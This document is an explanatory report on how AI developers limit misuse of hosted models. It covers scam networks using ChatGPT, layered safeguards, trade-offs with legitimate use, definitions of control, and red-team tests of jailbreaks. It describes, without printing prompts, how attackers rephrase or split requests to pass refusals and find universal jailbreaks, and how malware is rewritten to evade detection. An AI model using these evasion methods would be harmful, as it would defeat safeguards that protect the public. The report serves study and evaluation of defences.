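# Degrees of Control over Deployed AI Systems When Some Misuse Persists

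## Misuse of deployed AI systems and the means of limiting it

A person misuses an AI system when they use it to cause harm, against the rules of the organisation that built or runs it. Known cases include fraud, hacking of computer networks, propaganda and faked sexual images. The companies that offer these systems train them to refuse harmful requests. The companies also watch for abuse and close offenders' accounts, but some people still succeed in misusing the systems.

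OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a fairly ordinary case. A network of scam accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to invent dating profiles, write and translate messages to targets, and make pictures of forged passports and legal notices. Some of the scammers posed as police officers and demanded fines. After a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated the network, banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and to authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. Judging from their own messages, the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets by then. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses, and the total is unknown.

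There had been similar cases. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a job scam, also likely run from Cambodia. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) adds networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The same kind of misuse recurred, though nothing in these accounts shows that the same people returned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, most of them presumably for harmless tasks such as homework and emails.

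OpenAI did not prevent the fraud, but it did stop this network from using those accounts. Whether OpenAI controls ChatGPT depends on whether "control" means keeping harm under a fixed limit or reducing it compared with some baseline. Both meanings require defining a few terms first.

### Developers, operators and residual misuse

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. The operator runs the model as a service or builds it into a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a bank that builds its helpline on somebody else's model is only an operator. ChatGPT is a hosted model, which means it runs on OpenAI's computers and people reach it over a network, so OpenAI can inspect what they do with it.

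A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse. Residual misuse is misuse that succeeds, at least partly, despite all the safeguards. The Cambodian network's activity counts as residual misuse even though OpenAI caught it, because the scammers had already obtained their translations and forged documents.

Definitions of misuse differ slightly. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which would include a government tracking a persecuted minority with software built for that purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also requires that the user act against the developer's intent. This narrower definition is more useful for questions of control, because no developer's safeguard will stop a use that the developer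 approves of. The same paper distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

### Why some misuse gets through

Misuse is hard to limit partly because harmful and harmless users often ask for the same thing. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular computer network. The request could come from a criminal or from a security consultant hired by the network's owner to find its weak points, and the model usually lacks the context to tell them apart. Much of what the Cambodian network wanted looked even more innocent: translations, staff announcements and affectionate messages. A system that refused to translate affectionate messages would also fail couples who do not share a language.

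Misuse can also continue after a model refuses an openly harmful request. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement sought help with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the people running the campaign continued to use ChatGPT to polish their status reports on it, a kind of editing the model routinely does for office workers. Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who deliberately break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

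Attackers also adapt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that the more capable ones test its safeguards continuously, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains a good illustration of what they find. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys, the credentials with which a customer's software reaches a model, in the course of several break-ins. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack further organisations, among them a French retail chain. An identity check on the key's rightful owner would have done nothing here. (Anthropic warns that it chose its cases for being notable and new, so they are a poor guide to what most misuse looks like.)

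Offenders also adapt by moving to a new account, model or tool, which is usually called displacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders who used several companies' models for one job, including a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after a ban and seemed to be writing video prompts in ChatGPT for use in other models. The research organisation FAR.AI found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards differ greatly between companies and between kinds of danger, so a person refused by one model could look for a more compliant one.

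One way to limit misuse is to keep the details of safeguards secret. Anderljung and Hazell argue that such safeguards often work best this way, much as speed cameras work best when drivers do not know where they are. The argument has some merit, but secrecy also makes it harder for outside assessors to judge how much control an operator has. Bengio and colleagues note that developers already vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

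A safeguard that fails once in a million requests will fail about 100 times on a service that handles 100 million. Those failures would be a nuisance if they produced translated scam messages, but could be a catastrophe if they produced working instructions for a weapon.

The average rate also makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, because people who want it to fail look for ways to make it fail and can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 7 per cent chance of success, independently of the rest, ten attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 per cent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported a similar success rate for attackers who had ten tries at getting a specially written input past the safeguards of models released up to July 2025. An attacker who finds a method that works can also reuse it or share it until someone fixes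 the weakness.

### Where safeguards act

A developer or operator can step in at several points between the training of a model and the harm someone does with it. The table follows that order. The weaknesses in the last column are drawn mostly from the work of Bengio and colleagues, that of Shah and colleagues, and the cases above.

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
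| Capability and training | The developer removes dangerous material from the training data, or trains a dangerous skill out of the model afterwards. | Filters make mistakes on huge datasets, and removing a skill can damage honest uses. |
| Access and identity checks | The operator finds out who its customers are and gives riskier functions only to people it has vetted. | A thief can use a vetted customer's credentials. |
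| Refusals and classifiers | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and classifiers (programs that score text for signs of harm) block suspect prompts or answers. | Users rephrase a request or split it into innocent-looking parts. |
| Monitoring | People or programs read the use of the model, often across many sessions, and flag suspected misuse. | Some misuse looks like ordinary work, and enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research. |
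| Bans and reports | The operator closes accounts and sends evidence to other companies and to the authorities. | Offenders open new accounts or change to another model. |
| Repair | Staff study how an attacker got through and alter the safeguards to close the gap. | It helps only against later attempts. |
| Society's own defences | Banks, online platforms, software makers and police block the harm or limit it outside the AI system. | The operator does not run them. |

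Several of these measures usually work together. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigators, and used what it learned from them to update its classifiers, so the same cases involved monitoring, bans and repair. Information can also pass between the stages in the opposite direction, as in the Cambodian case, where an outside company supplied the first lead.

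Most of the table applies only to hosted models. Shah and colleagues add protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, because anyone who has them can often remove the model's refusals with some further training. This protection can't restrict access to an open-weight model, since its developer makes the weights available to everyone.

Engineers call the stacking of imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". Bengio and colleagues compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice may have solid cheese behind it. If three safeguards each independently miss a tenth of all attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But independence is a strong assumption. When a scammer asks for a translation of an affectionate message, nothing in the text is wrong, so the request gets past the refusal training, the classifier and the monitor alike.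 Against requests like that, three safeguards may stop hardly more than one would.

Society's defences can also weaken. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian state espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Improvements in AI also help defenders, who can use the same capabilities to find and patch flaws, and it is hard to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

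### The trade-off with legitimate use

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and sort measures by when they act. Capability restriction limits what systems can do, who may use them and for what. Harm mitigation takes effect once misuse has happened, for instance when a social network finds faked sexual images and stops people from sharing them. Harm response deals with the aftermath through punishment, compensation and rule changes. The categories overlap a little in practice, because an account ban both removes a capability and penalizes the user.

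In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary for general readers, Anderljung and Hazell expect early measures to be less precise than later ones, because a company that acts later knows more about what the person did. For example, a rule that bars a model from producing any text about violence would stop some harmful writing, but it would also stop a novelist from writing a murder scene and a student from analysing one. Filters at the time could be even less precise. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

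They generally prefer mitigation and response, except where the possible harm is very large, where later measures would not do enough, or where a restriction can reduce misuse with little effect on other uses. Chemical weapons meet at least the first two conditions, since a release could do great harm that punishing the culprit would not undo. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity. Within a few hours the program, running on an old laptop, had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

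Anderljung and Hazell also put the trade-off into a formula, a product of four fractions:

- the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses;
- the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a legitimate use;
- the share of misuses that the measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake;
- the average effect on a misuse it catches divided by the average effect on a legitimate use it catches.

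They call the product of the first two the Value Ratio and the product of the last two the Targetedness Ratio. (Their prose inverts the definition of targetedness at one point, but the equation and the rest of the argument put misuse in the numerator.) The full formula gives the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, and a result above one favours the measure.

In a hypothetical million sessions, 100 are misuse, and a filter blocks 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 90 misuses and 9,999 legitimate sessions, or about 111 legitimate sessions for each misuse. The filter is worth having only if the average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate session does good. Serious help with a biological weapon far exceeds that threshold, but translating one of several hundred messages in a romance scam may not reach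 it.

Displacement lowers the numerator of the fourth fraction. If a scammer moves to another chatbot, the filter has caught the misuse but prevented very little harm. The operator can lower the denominator by flagging a suspicious session for review instead of blocking it, so that an honest user who trips the filter hardly notices. Anderljung and Hazell similarly recommend looking at a user's behaviour over many outputs before reducing access.

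Data are scarcest for the first two fractions. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-generated material being used in scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are, so an operator setting a filter's threshold has to estimate both.

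## What control means when some misuse remains

An operator that chooses a threshold for its filter accepts that some misuse will get past it. Whether the operator still controls the system depends on what control is, a question that writers on AI have given little attention. Most of them focus on misalignment rather than misuse, and many describe how people might lose control without first defining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and offer a definition. They say that to be in control, someone must be able to choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" but not certain to be met, and then achieve them reliably.

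A goal here is a state of the world that a person, a company or a looser group wants. The definition suits misuse fairly well because it covers anything that keeps people from reaching their goals, whether a faulty machine or a criminal. An operator's goal might be that no more than 250 people a year lose money to scams written with its chatbot.

Chin and colleagues don't count a foregone conclusion as control, pointing out that nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it happens. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model is too weak at chemistry to help with a nerve agent can't credit its safeguards for the absence of AI-designed nerve agents. They also exclude success by chance alone, so an operator that goes a month without serious misuse because nobody tried was merely lucky.

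### What an operator needs in order to have control

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Their examples are mostly thermostats and delivery lorries, but the same requirements apply to an operator facing misuse.

An operator in control must be able to set attainable goals and change them. It can probably close a scam network's accounts within two days of a credible report, but it cannot stop every scammer from getting a useful translation, because a scammer's affectionate message reads like anyone else's. Goals go out of date when the system changes, so an operator that wrote its rules for a chatbot producing text needs new ones when the chatbot starts producing video. Goals can also drift, as in Chin and colleagues' example of researchers who begin by wanting to publish good work and end by wanting to publish a lot of it. A safety team could similarly shift from reducing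 the number of victims to increasing the number of bans, because bans are easier to count.

The operator then needs a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A monitor flags a session, an employee or a program classifies it, and the operator refuses a request, closes an account or warns a bank. Each step can fail by itself. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that cuts routes after studying data from its timetable app, and so overlooks elderly passengers who don't use the app. An operator that estimates misuse from the accounts it has caught makes a similar mistake, because the most skilful offenders are missing from its data. Decisions go wrong when the operator misjudges how offenders will respond. An intervention can also block one route but leave another open. France's Maginot Line was a sound fortification, but the German army went through Belgium.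 Similarly, a ban may only send a scammer to another chatbot.

Even a working loop can be too weak. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a system needs enough different responses to counteract the disturbances it will meet, a principle he called the law of requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and even a strong heater is useless if the thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Volume can also overwhelm an operator. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That produces roughly 10,000 false alarms a day, and fifty reviewers who each read 100 sessions a day can check only half of them, before counting any real misuse. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. An operator may be able to suspend an account in seconds,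 but if its policy is to send three warnings first, its actual response will be slower.

The remaining requirement is that the parts of the organisation have compatible goals. A growth team that makes sign-up effortless undoes some of the work of a safety team trying to keep banned users out. Targets can also cause trouble. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery firm that pays drivers a bonus for deliveries, measured by barcode scans at the address, and a driver who scans the parcels and keeps them. Reviewers with a quota of closed alerts could likewise close alerts without reading them. The operator could give reviewers a strict script, but Chin and colleagues warn that enforced alignment usually narrows the range of responses. Reviewers with a script may not know how to handle a scheme nobody foresaw.

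Offenders are outside the operator's organisation, so the operator can't correct their goals by correcting its own. In Chin and colleagues' terms, they are part of the environment, like the blizzard. The important difference is that offenders look for weaknesses to exploit.

### Why "reliably" leaves room for failure

Chin and colleagues deliberately put no number on "reliably", leaving it to whoever sets the goal and to the circumstances. They mention engineers who want equipment to stay within its operating conditions 95 per cent of the time, which allows it to be outside them for about 18 days a year.

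They also deny that anyone has "absolute control", meaning certainty of achieving one's goals. Nobody can guarantee that a goal is achievable. The loop may have a flaw or break down, no system has a response to every possible disturbance, and an organisation that works through other people hands some of its power to them. These problems rule out certainty, but not fixed limits. An operator can keep fraud below a stated ceiling year after year without being certain that it will do so next year.

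Their image of a shepherd with a dog fits misuse particularly well. The shepherd controls the flock, but not every sheep at every moment. Similarly, an operator might hold down the total amount of fraud without being able to stop any particular attempt. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a related distinction between preventing a harm, which either succeeds or fails, and managing a risk, which can be done better or worse.

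Identity checks and bans change what criminals can get done, even though an operator can't command criminals. Some social theorists would say that the operator therefore controls nothing. Watson and Brezovec, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternative these theorists recommend, observing a system and shaping its conditions, is close to what they mean by control, and that seems right for misuse.

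A more serious difficulty is that the party that sets the goal also decides how reliably it must be met. Under this definition, a company that aims to stop half of all fraud on its service, and regularly does, is in control with respect to that goal, though victims of the remaining fraud may disagree. The definition helps identify where control breaks down, but the limit on acceptable misuse has to come from another source.

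### Watching without the power to act

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight because the two get confused. They use "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for measures that belong to policy and governance or come after the event. They draw on research about company boards, which treats control as the capacity to start, limit or stop an action, and oversight as watching what others do, perhaps without intervening. A team that learns from last month's logs that a user obtained working malware has oversight, but it has control only if it can also act, such as by blocking the next request of that kind. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can prevent harm only when the people doing it also have some control.

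Whether a safeguard counts as control depends partly on where one draws the edges of the system. A factory's quality inspector, for example, can be seen as an outside check on an automated line or as a component of one larger system. Similarly, a classifier that reads a chatbot's answer before the user sees it acts after the model has finished writing, but it is a control for the service as a whole because it keeps harmful text from reaching anyone. Banning an account is only partly control, since it comes too late to stop the scam that prompted it but can prevent the next one from that account.

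How useful late action is depends on the harm. Banks sometimes catch fraud soon enough to reverse the payment, as Manheim and Homewood mention, but nobody can take back instructions for making a toxin once someone has copied them.

A control that someone has bypassed is different from no control, because it may still have limited misuse to some degree. If a user needs three days to find a way past a model's refusals, the refusals have failed, but they have delayed that user and probably turned away people with less patience.

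For organisations with no better measure of supervision, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. For misuse, these rates can naturally be read as the share of misuse that happens where the operator is looking, the share of that misuse the operator notices, and the share of noticed cases in which it stops the harm. If the rates are 90, 80 and 50 per cent, the operator stops the harm in 36 per cent of all cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). If it never acts on what it notices, the product is zero, however high the other two rates are.

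The measure is crude, since it gives the same weight to a fake dating profile and a working virus. An operator can also overestimate its coverage by using the share of all sessions it monitors, when offenders prefer the sessions it doesn't monitor. It may have little interest in correcting the estimate, since Manheim and Homewood note that firms have an incentive to hide their failures, or at least to avoid looking hard for them.

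### Severity and persistence

Chin and colleagues' definition applies equally to a lost holiday deposit and a poisoned reservoir. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) distinguishes such harms on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. The playbook compares interrupting a harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes halfway, because the damage already done remains.

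They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three bands:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

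The taxonomy separates Deviation from Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into the Bounded band and the other four into the Strict band.

Stix and colleagues made these scales for AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Apollo Research's own summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), lists misalignment and other malfunctions as triggers, but not misuse by people. Severity applies to misuse unchanged, since a victim's loss is the same whether a criminal or a malfunction caused it.

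Stix and colleagues divide persistence into the difficulty of preventing further unintended actions by the AI system and the difficulty of interrupting the harmful process it has already started. For misuse, the counterparts would be the difficulty of keeping the offender from using the system again and of halting the harm under way. An operator can always end misuse of a hosted model by turning the model off for everyone, so the hard part is excluding one offender while serving everybody else. Halting the harm under way is largely up to others. Revoking a stolen access key ends the thief's use of the model through that key, but it doesn't retrieve the data the thief has already taken from a retailer.

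The bands carry over least well to misuse. Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so every scenario on their chart has the same position on both scales. They acknowledge that the two can differ but consider them close enough for their 12 scenarios. In misuse they are often far apart. A romance scam, for example, harms few people at a time, but such scams are very hard to stamp out. The $1.4 billion line also applies to single events. If 300,000 people each lost $5,000 to scams in a year, the total would be $1.5 billion, although no single scam would come close to the line.

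### Fixed limits and baselines

Suppose 2,000 attempts at misuse would succeed in a year if an operator ran its system without safeguards. With safeguards, 200 succeed. If no such system existed, 150 would still succeed, because offenders would fall back on search engines, hired help and their own skill. The verdict on that year will be quite different depending on whether the 200 is compared with the 2,000 or the 150.

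| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No successful misuse | 200 against 0 | The operator fails. |
| A ceiling of 250 successes | 200 against 250 | The operator passes. |
| The same system without safeguards | 200 against 2,000 | Safeguards cut successes by 90 per cent. |
| The successes that the unprotected system would add | 1,800 removed out of 1,850 | Safeguards remove 97 per cent of them. |
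| A world with no such system | 200 against 150 | Successes are 33 per cent higher. |

A company could truthfully advertise the 97 per cent, and a critic could truthfully report that successful misuse had risen by a third.

The zero standard and the ceiling are both forms of absolute control, because neither depends on what would have happened otherwise. The zero standard is most persuasive where a single successful misuse would be intolerable, such as one that causes an epidemic. It also leaves the operator no room to negotiate how much misuse is acceptable, and one confirmed case is enough to show that the operator has not met it.

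Zero misuse may be unattainable for a system with millions of users, and nobody can be in control of an unattainable goal in Chin and colleagues' sense. An operator could reach zero by withdrawing the system, or at least the dangerous capability, but every honest user would lose it too. Proving that misuse is zero is even harder. If each test has a chance p of a successful attack, the chance of no success in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 3,000 tests without a successful attack are still compatible with one success in every 1,000 attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the tests provide even less assurance against them.

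A ceiling on successful misuse is easier to reach, and it still limits the harm people suffer. But someone has to choose the acceptance threshold, and people disagree about where to set it. Whether an operator stays under the ceiling also depends on factors outside its control. If twice as many criminals take up fraud next year, the same safeguards might let 400 attempts through and exceed a ceiling of 250. If criminals lose interest, the operator could meet the ceiling with worse safeguards. Ceilings for individual companies also add up, so ten operators that each allow no more than 250 successes could together allow 2,500.

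Relative control partly adjusts for a rise in attempted misuse, because the baseline rises too. It compares a system with the same system without safeguards, which isolates the effect of the operator's measures. Testers can estimate this effect by attacking the model with safeguards on and off. But a large percentage reduction can still leave an unacceptable amount of misuse. Suppose a more capable successor would permit 20,000 successful attempts without safeguards. The same 90 per cent reduction would leave 2,000, ten times as many as before. If the new model's safeguards instead held successful attempts at 200, the reduction would rise to 99 per cent only because the unprotected model had become more dangerous.

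Comparing the actual world with one that has no such system addresses what the public may most want to know, which is whether the system has made things worse. The difference in successes is the system's uplift, which risk modellers try to estimate. But nobody can observe the world without the system, so its figure of 150 successes is uncertain. If the true figure could be anywhere between 100 and 220, the system might have added as many as 100 successes or prevented as many as 20 (a criminal who relies on a monitored chatbot may be easier to catch), and the operator wouldn't know which. This doubt doesn't affect the 90 per cent figure, which is calculated without the 150.

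Offenders can usually also turn to rival models. Suppose 190 of the attempts would succeed with those models if this system disappeared. Compared with the alternatives attackers already have, the system adds only 10 successes, an increase of about 5 per cent. The practical argument for this baseline is that refusing help an offender can get elsewhere in five minutes prevents little harm and inconveniences honest users.

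The objection is that every developer can correctly say it adds almost nothing to what its rivals already offer, even though together they have raised the total from 150 to 200. The baseline also rises whenever someone releases a less careful model, so a developer could let its own safeguards weaken and look no worse.

Chin and colleagues also call control "relative", but in the sense that it depends on who has it and at what level. In their example, the captain of the Titanic lost both his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still achieved their more important goals of surviving and reaching America. In the Cambodian scam case, OpenAI failed at the level of individual messages but eventually succeeded at the level of accounts. Even after choosing OpenAI as the party and its accounts as the level, one still has to choose a baseline to compare the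 year's fraud with.

### One catastrophe among 200 successes

Counting successful misuses gives each one equal weight. Suppose that 199 of 200 are frauds that cost $5,000 each, or $995,000 in total, and the other is an attack on a hospital network that costs $50 million. The attack accounts for 98 per cent of the damage.

Suppose also that, without safeguards, the hospital attack would have succeeded alongside 1,999 of these frauds. The damage would have been $59.995 million, compared with $50.995 million with safeguards. So the safeguards cut successes by 90 per cent but damage by only 15 per cent. If they had stopped the hospital attack and none of the frauds, they would have prevented one of the 2,000 successes and cut damage by 83 per cent.

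An operator that reports only the number of cases therefore has a reason to concentrate on common, easy frauds. How long the harm lasts could widen the gap further, if the hospital needed months to restore its systems while the banks reversed some of the fraudulent payments. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to patients in the meantime, so anyone who adds up different kinds of harm has to justify how they weight them.

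### What a statement of degree has to name

The statement "We have 90 per cent control over misuse" is too incomplete to be true or false. It leaves out whose control is meant. A bank that runs a helpline on somebody else's model can close its customers' accounts but can't retrain the model, while the developer may be able to retrain it without knowing who the bank's customers are. The statement must also specify the harm and whether the percentage refers to cases or losses, because in the hospital example the figure is 90 per cent for cases and 15 per cent for losses. It needs a limit or a baseline too, since the figure also depends on that.

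The length of the assessment period matters most for rare harms. If a catastrophe happens at random, on average once in ten years, about 90 per cent of years will pass without one, so one year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of control. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

Confidence, which is how sure anyone can be of the figures, is easy to mistake for reliability, which is how often the operator achieves its goal. The 200 successes would in practice be an estimate, because an operator never sees all the misuse it fails to stop. A usable statement might therefore be that, with 90 per cent confidence, an operator's safeguards cut successful fraud through its own hosted service by 85 to 93 per cent between January and December, compared with the same service without them. Attacks on hospitals would need a separate statement, and a single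 year would probably contain too few of them to support any percentage.

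## Red-team experiments on preventing misuse

A red team is a group of people who try, with permission, to defeat a system's safeguards in order to measure how strong those safeguards are. Unlike an operator facing real offenders, the team knows about every attack, so it can record which attacks failed and which succeeded. The main weakness of these experiments is that they cover only the attacks the testers thought of and had time to try.

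### How a safeguard evaluation runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which proposes five principles that also serve as steps to follow in order. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises each principle.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards must achieve. In AISI's example, a usage rule that forbids malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Taken literally, "prevent" sets the zero standard, which no developer can meet for long. A requirement that safeguards hold against a novice with a week to spend on the attack is more attainable, and testers can check it.

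The developer then describes its safeguards, which AISI sorts into three types. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help from it. Access safeguards keep attackers away from the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two types working as attackers adapt. The procedure does not cover protecting the model's weights from theft.

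The next step is to gather evidence. A red team can attack all the safeguards together or one component at a time. Testers can also run the safeguards on an existing set of harmful requests, or have software search for weaknesses. AISI wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

People keep finding new jailbreaks (methods of getting past safeguards), so the developer also needs a plan for regular reassessment after release. Finally, the developer argues that the evidence and the plan together are enough to meet the requirement it began with. AISI recommends asking outsiders to criticize this argument and publishing it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

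The steps do not include a threshold for passing. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends shared benchmarks and a separate assessment of each way a developer offers a model, because the same model may have weaker safeguards on one platform than on another. It also notes that most evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Red-team results therefore usually cover only system safeguards.

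Outside testing also depends on developers' cooperation. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might not give AISI access to their newest models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

### What testers measure

Testers commonly report four kinds of result, which bear on control in different ways.

| Measure | Bearing on control | What it leaves out |
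|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | Absolute control, if the operator has set a limit on successes and can estimate how many attempts to expect. Relative control, if testers repeat the attacks without safeguards. | How hard and how often real attackers will try |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Relative control, as the delay that safeguards add | What happens once someone has found the jailbreak |
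| Usefulness of the answer | Relative control, compared with an unprotected model or with other tools | Whether the attacker could carry out the instructions |
| Share of harmless requests refused | Neither. It is part of the price of control. | Which users bear the cost |

The first measure, often called the attack success rate, is the easiest to calculate and probably the easiest to misread. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the four models AISI tested in 2024 gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers made the same attack five times in a row. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes a larger exercise in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4 per cent.

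Repetition alone doesn't explain the gap, because five independent tries with a 3.4 per cent chance each would succeed at least once only about 16 per cent of the time. The rest of the difference must come from the models, the requests and the attacks that the testers chose. Even the lower figure wasn't reassuring to the developers, since all 22 models proved vulnerable.

Expert hours more closely measure the effort an attacker would need. Testers usually count the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden requests. An attacker who has one doesn't have to start again for each question. Estimating risk from these hours requires further assumptions about who will try and how often. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of an argument that connects the two.

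A model that stops refusing may still give poor help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, to measure this for two jailbreaks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but it answered 49 per cent correctly under one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent under the other. Guessing would yield about 25 per cent. A tester who recorded only whether the model complied would have counted the two jailbreaks as equally successful.

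Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that evaluations should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to do harm. A red-team experiment would do this by giving one group the jailbroken model's answers and another only the usual resources, then comparing what the two groups could do. Such a study is slower and more expensive than grading text, and for weapons it would have to stop before it became dangerous itself.

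The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted an easier way to compare a jailbroken model with the tools attackers can already get. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft grades jailbreaks for cyber attacks from zero to three on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A zero for capability gain means that the jailbroken model helps no more than those tools, and a three means that it helps about as much as a model with no safeguards.

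The scale's zero point also shifts if other tools improve. A jailbreak graded two in 2026 might then be graded zero in 2028, although it gives the attacker the same help. This is reasonable for a team deciding which weakness to repair first, but falling grades would not prove that a company's safeguards had improved. The forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

### AISI's jailbreak times

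No developer has met the standard of zero misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. With these jailbreaks, they could reliably extract forbidden information that was about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The safeguards delayed the testers while they searched for a jailbreak, but made little difference once they had one.

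AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to comply with requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold difference. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The comparison rests on one stress test of each system. The published result doesn't show how much the time would vary between experts, or between attempts by the same expert, so the figure of 40 has no margin of error. AISI doesn't name the systems or say that the same company made both. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was less careful in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which describes an increase "between model generations", a phrase that suggests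 a general trend.

The experts' tasks also differed between the two tests. In the first, the expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public. In the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak leaked, the next attacker might need only minutes to use it, until the developer fixed the weakness. Expert hours therefore measure the first attacker's effort much better than that of later attackers.

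AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It also warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Both points make the result look less alarming. However, in February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours a person needs may overstate how hard an attack is for someone with good software.

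Biological misuse is among the best-defended categories, and the 40-fold figure doesn't apply to the others. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. One reason is that developers build some classifiers for a single subject. AISI suggests another reason is that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without hindering honest users. Fraud is harder to block because it involves subjects with many harmless uses.

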